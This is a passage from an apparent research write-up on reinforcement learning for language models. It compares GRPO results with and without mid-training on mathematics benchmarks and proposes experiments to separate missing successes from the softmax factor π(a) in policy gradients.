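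The next table gives the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Preparation | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| 16 solutions per problem | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 solutions per problem | 48.2% | 47.6% |

GRPO reduced the range of problems that the model could solve when there was no mid-training, but hardly changed it after mid-training. This is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning works better from a less concentrated policy, but the experiment didn't measure how long a plateau lasts. The original model already solved 37% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark on the first attempt.

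With the number of training examples held fixed, 16 solutions to each of 463 problems worked better than one solution to each of 7,408 problems. But when the varied solutions ended in wrong answers, the model did worse after GRPO than without any mid-training. Spreading out the model's probabilities therefore helps only if they spread to continuations that lead to correct answers, which also makes successes easier to sample.

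### What would isolate the softmax effect

None of these experiments isolates the softmax effect in a model that generates text. The classification experiments with exact gradients come closest, but they have few possible outputs and don't separate hard examples from easy ones.

The natural gradient would be a useful comparison because in theory it removes the factor π(a). Razin and colleagues call it impractical for language models based on the size of the Fisher matrix rather than on an experiment, so approximations might still be practical. A comparison would need many samples per step, or noise could hide the benefit.

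A more direct test could compare three ways of training a model on a task where it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The first, the control, would sample responses as usual. The second would use hints to produce many more successes, but weight each response by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The third would train on the same successes without this weighting, which removes the factor π(a). If the second method improved much faster than the control, the main problem would be missing successes. If it was as slow as the control and only the third improved quickly, the main problem would be the small factor π(a) in the gradient.
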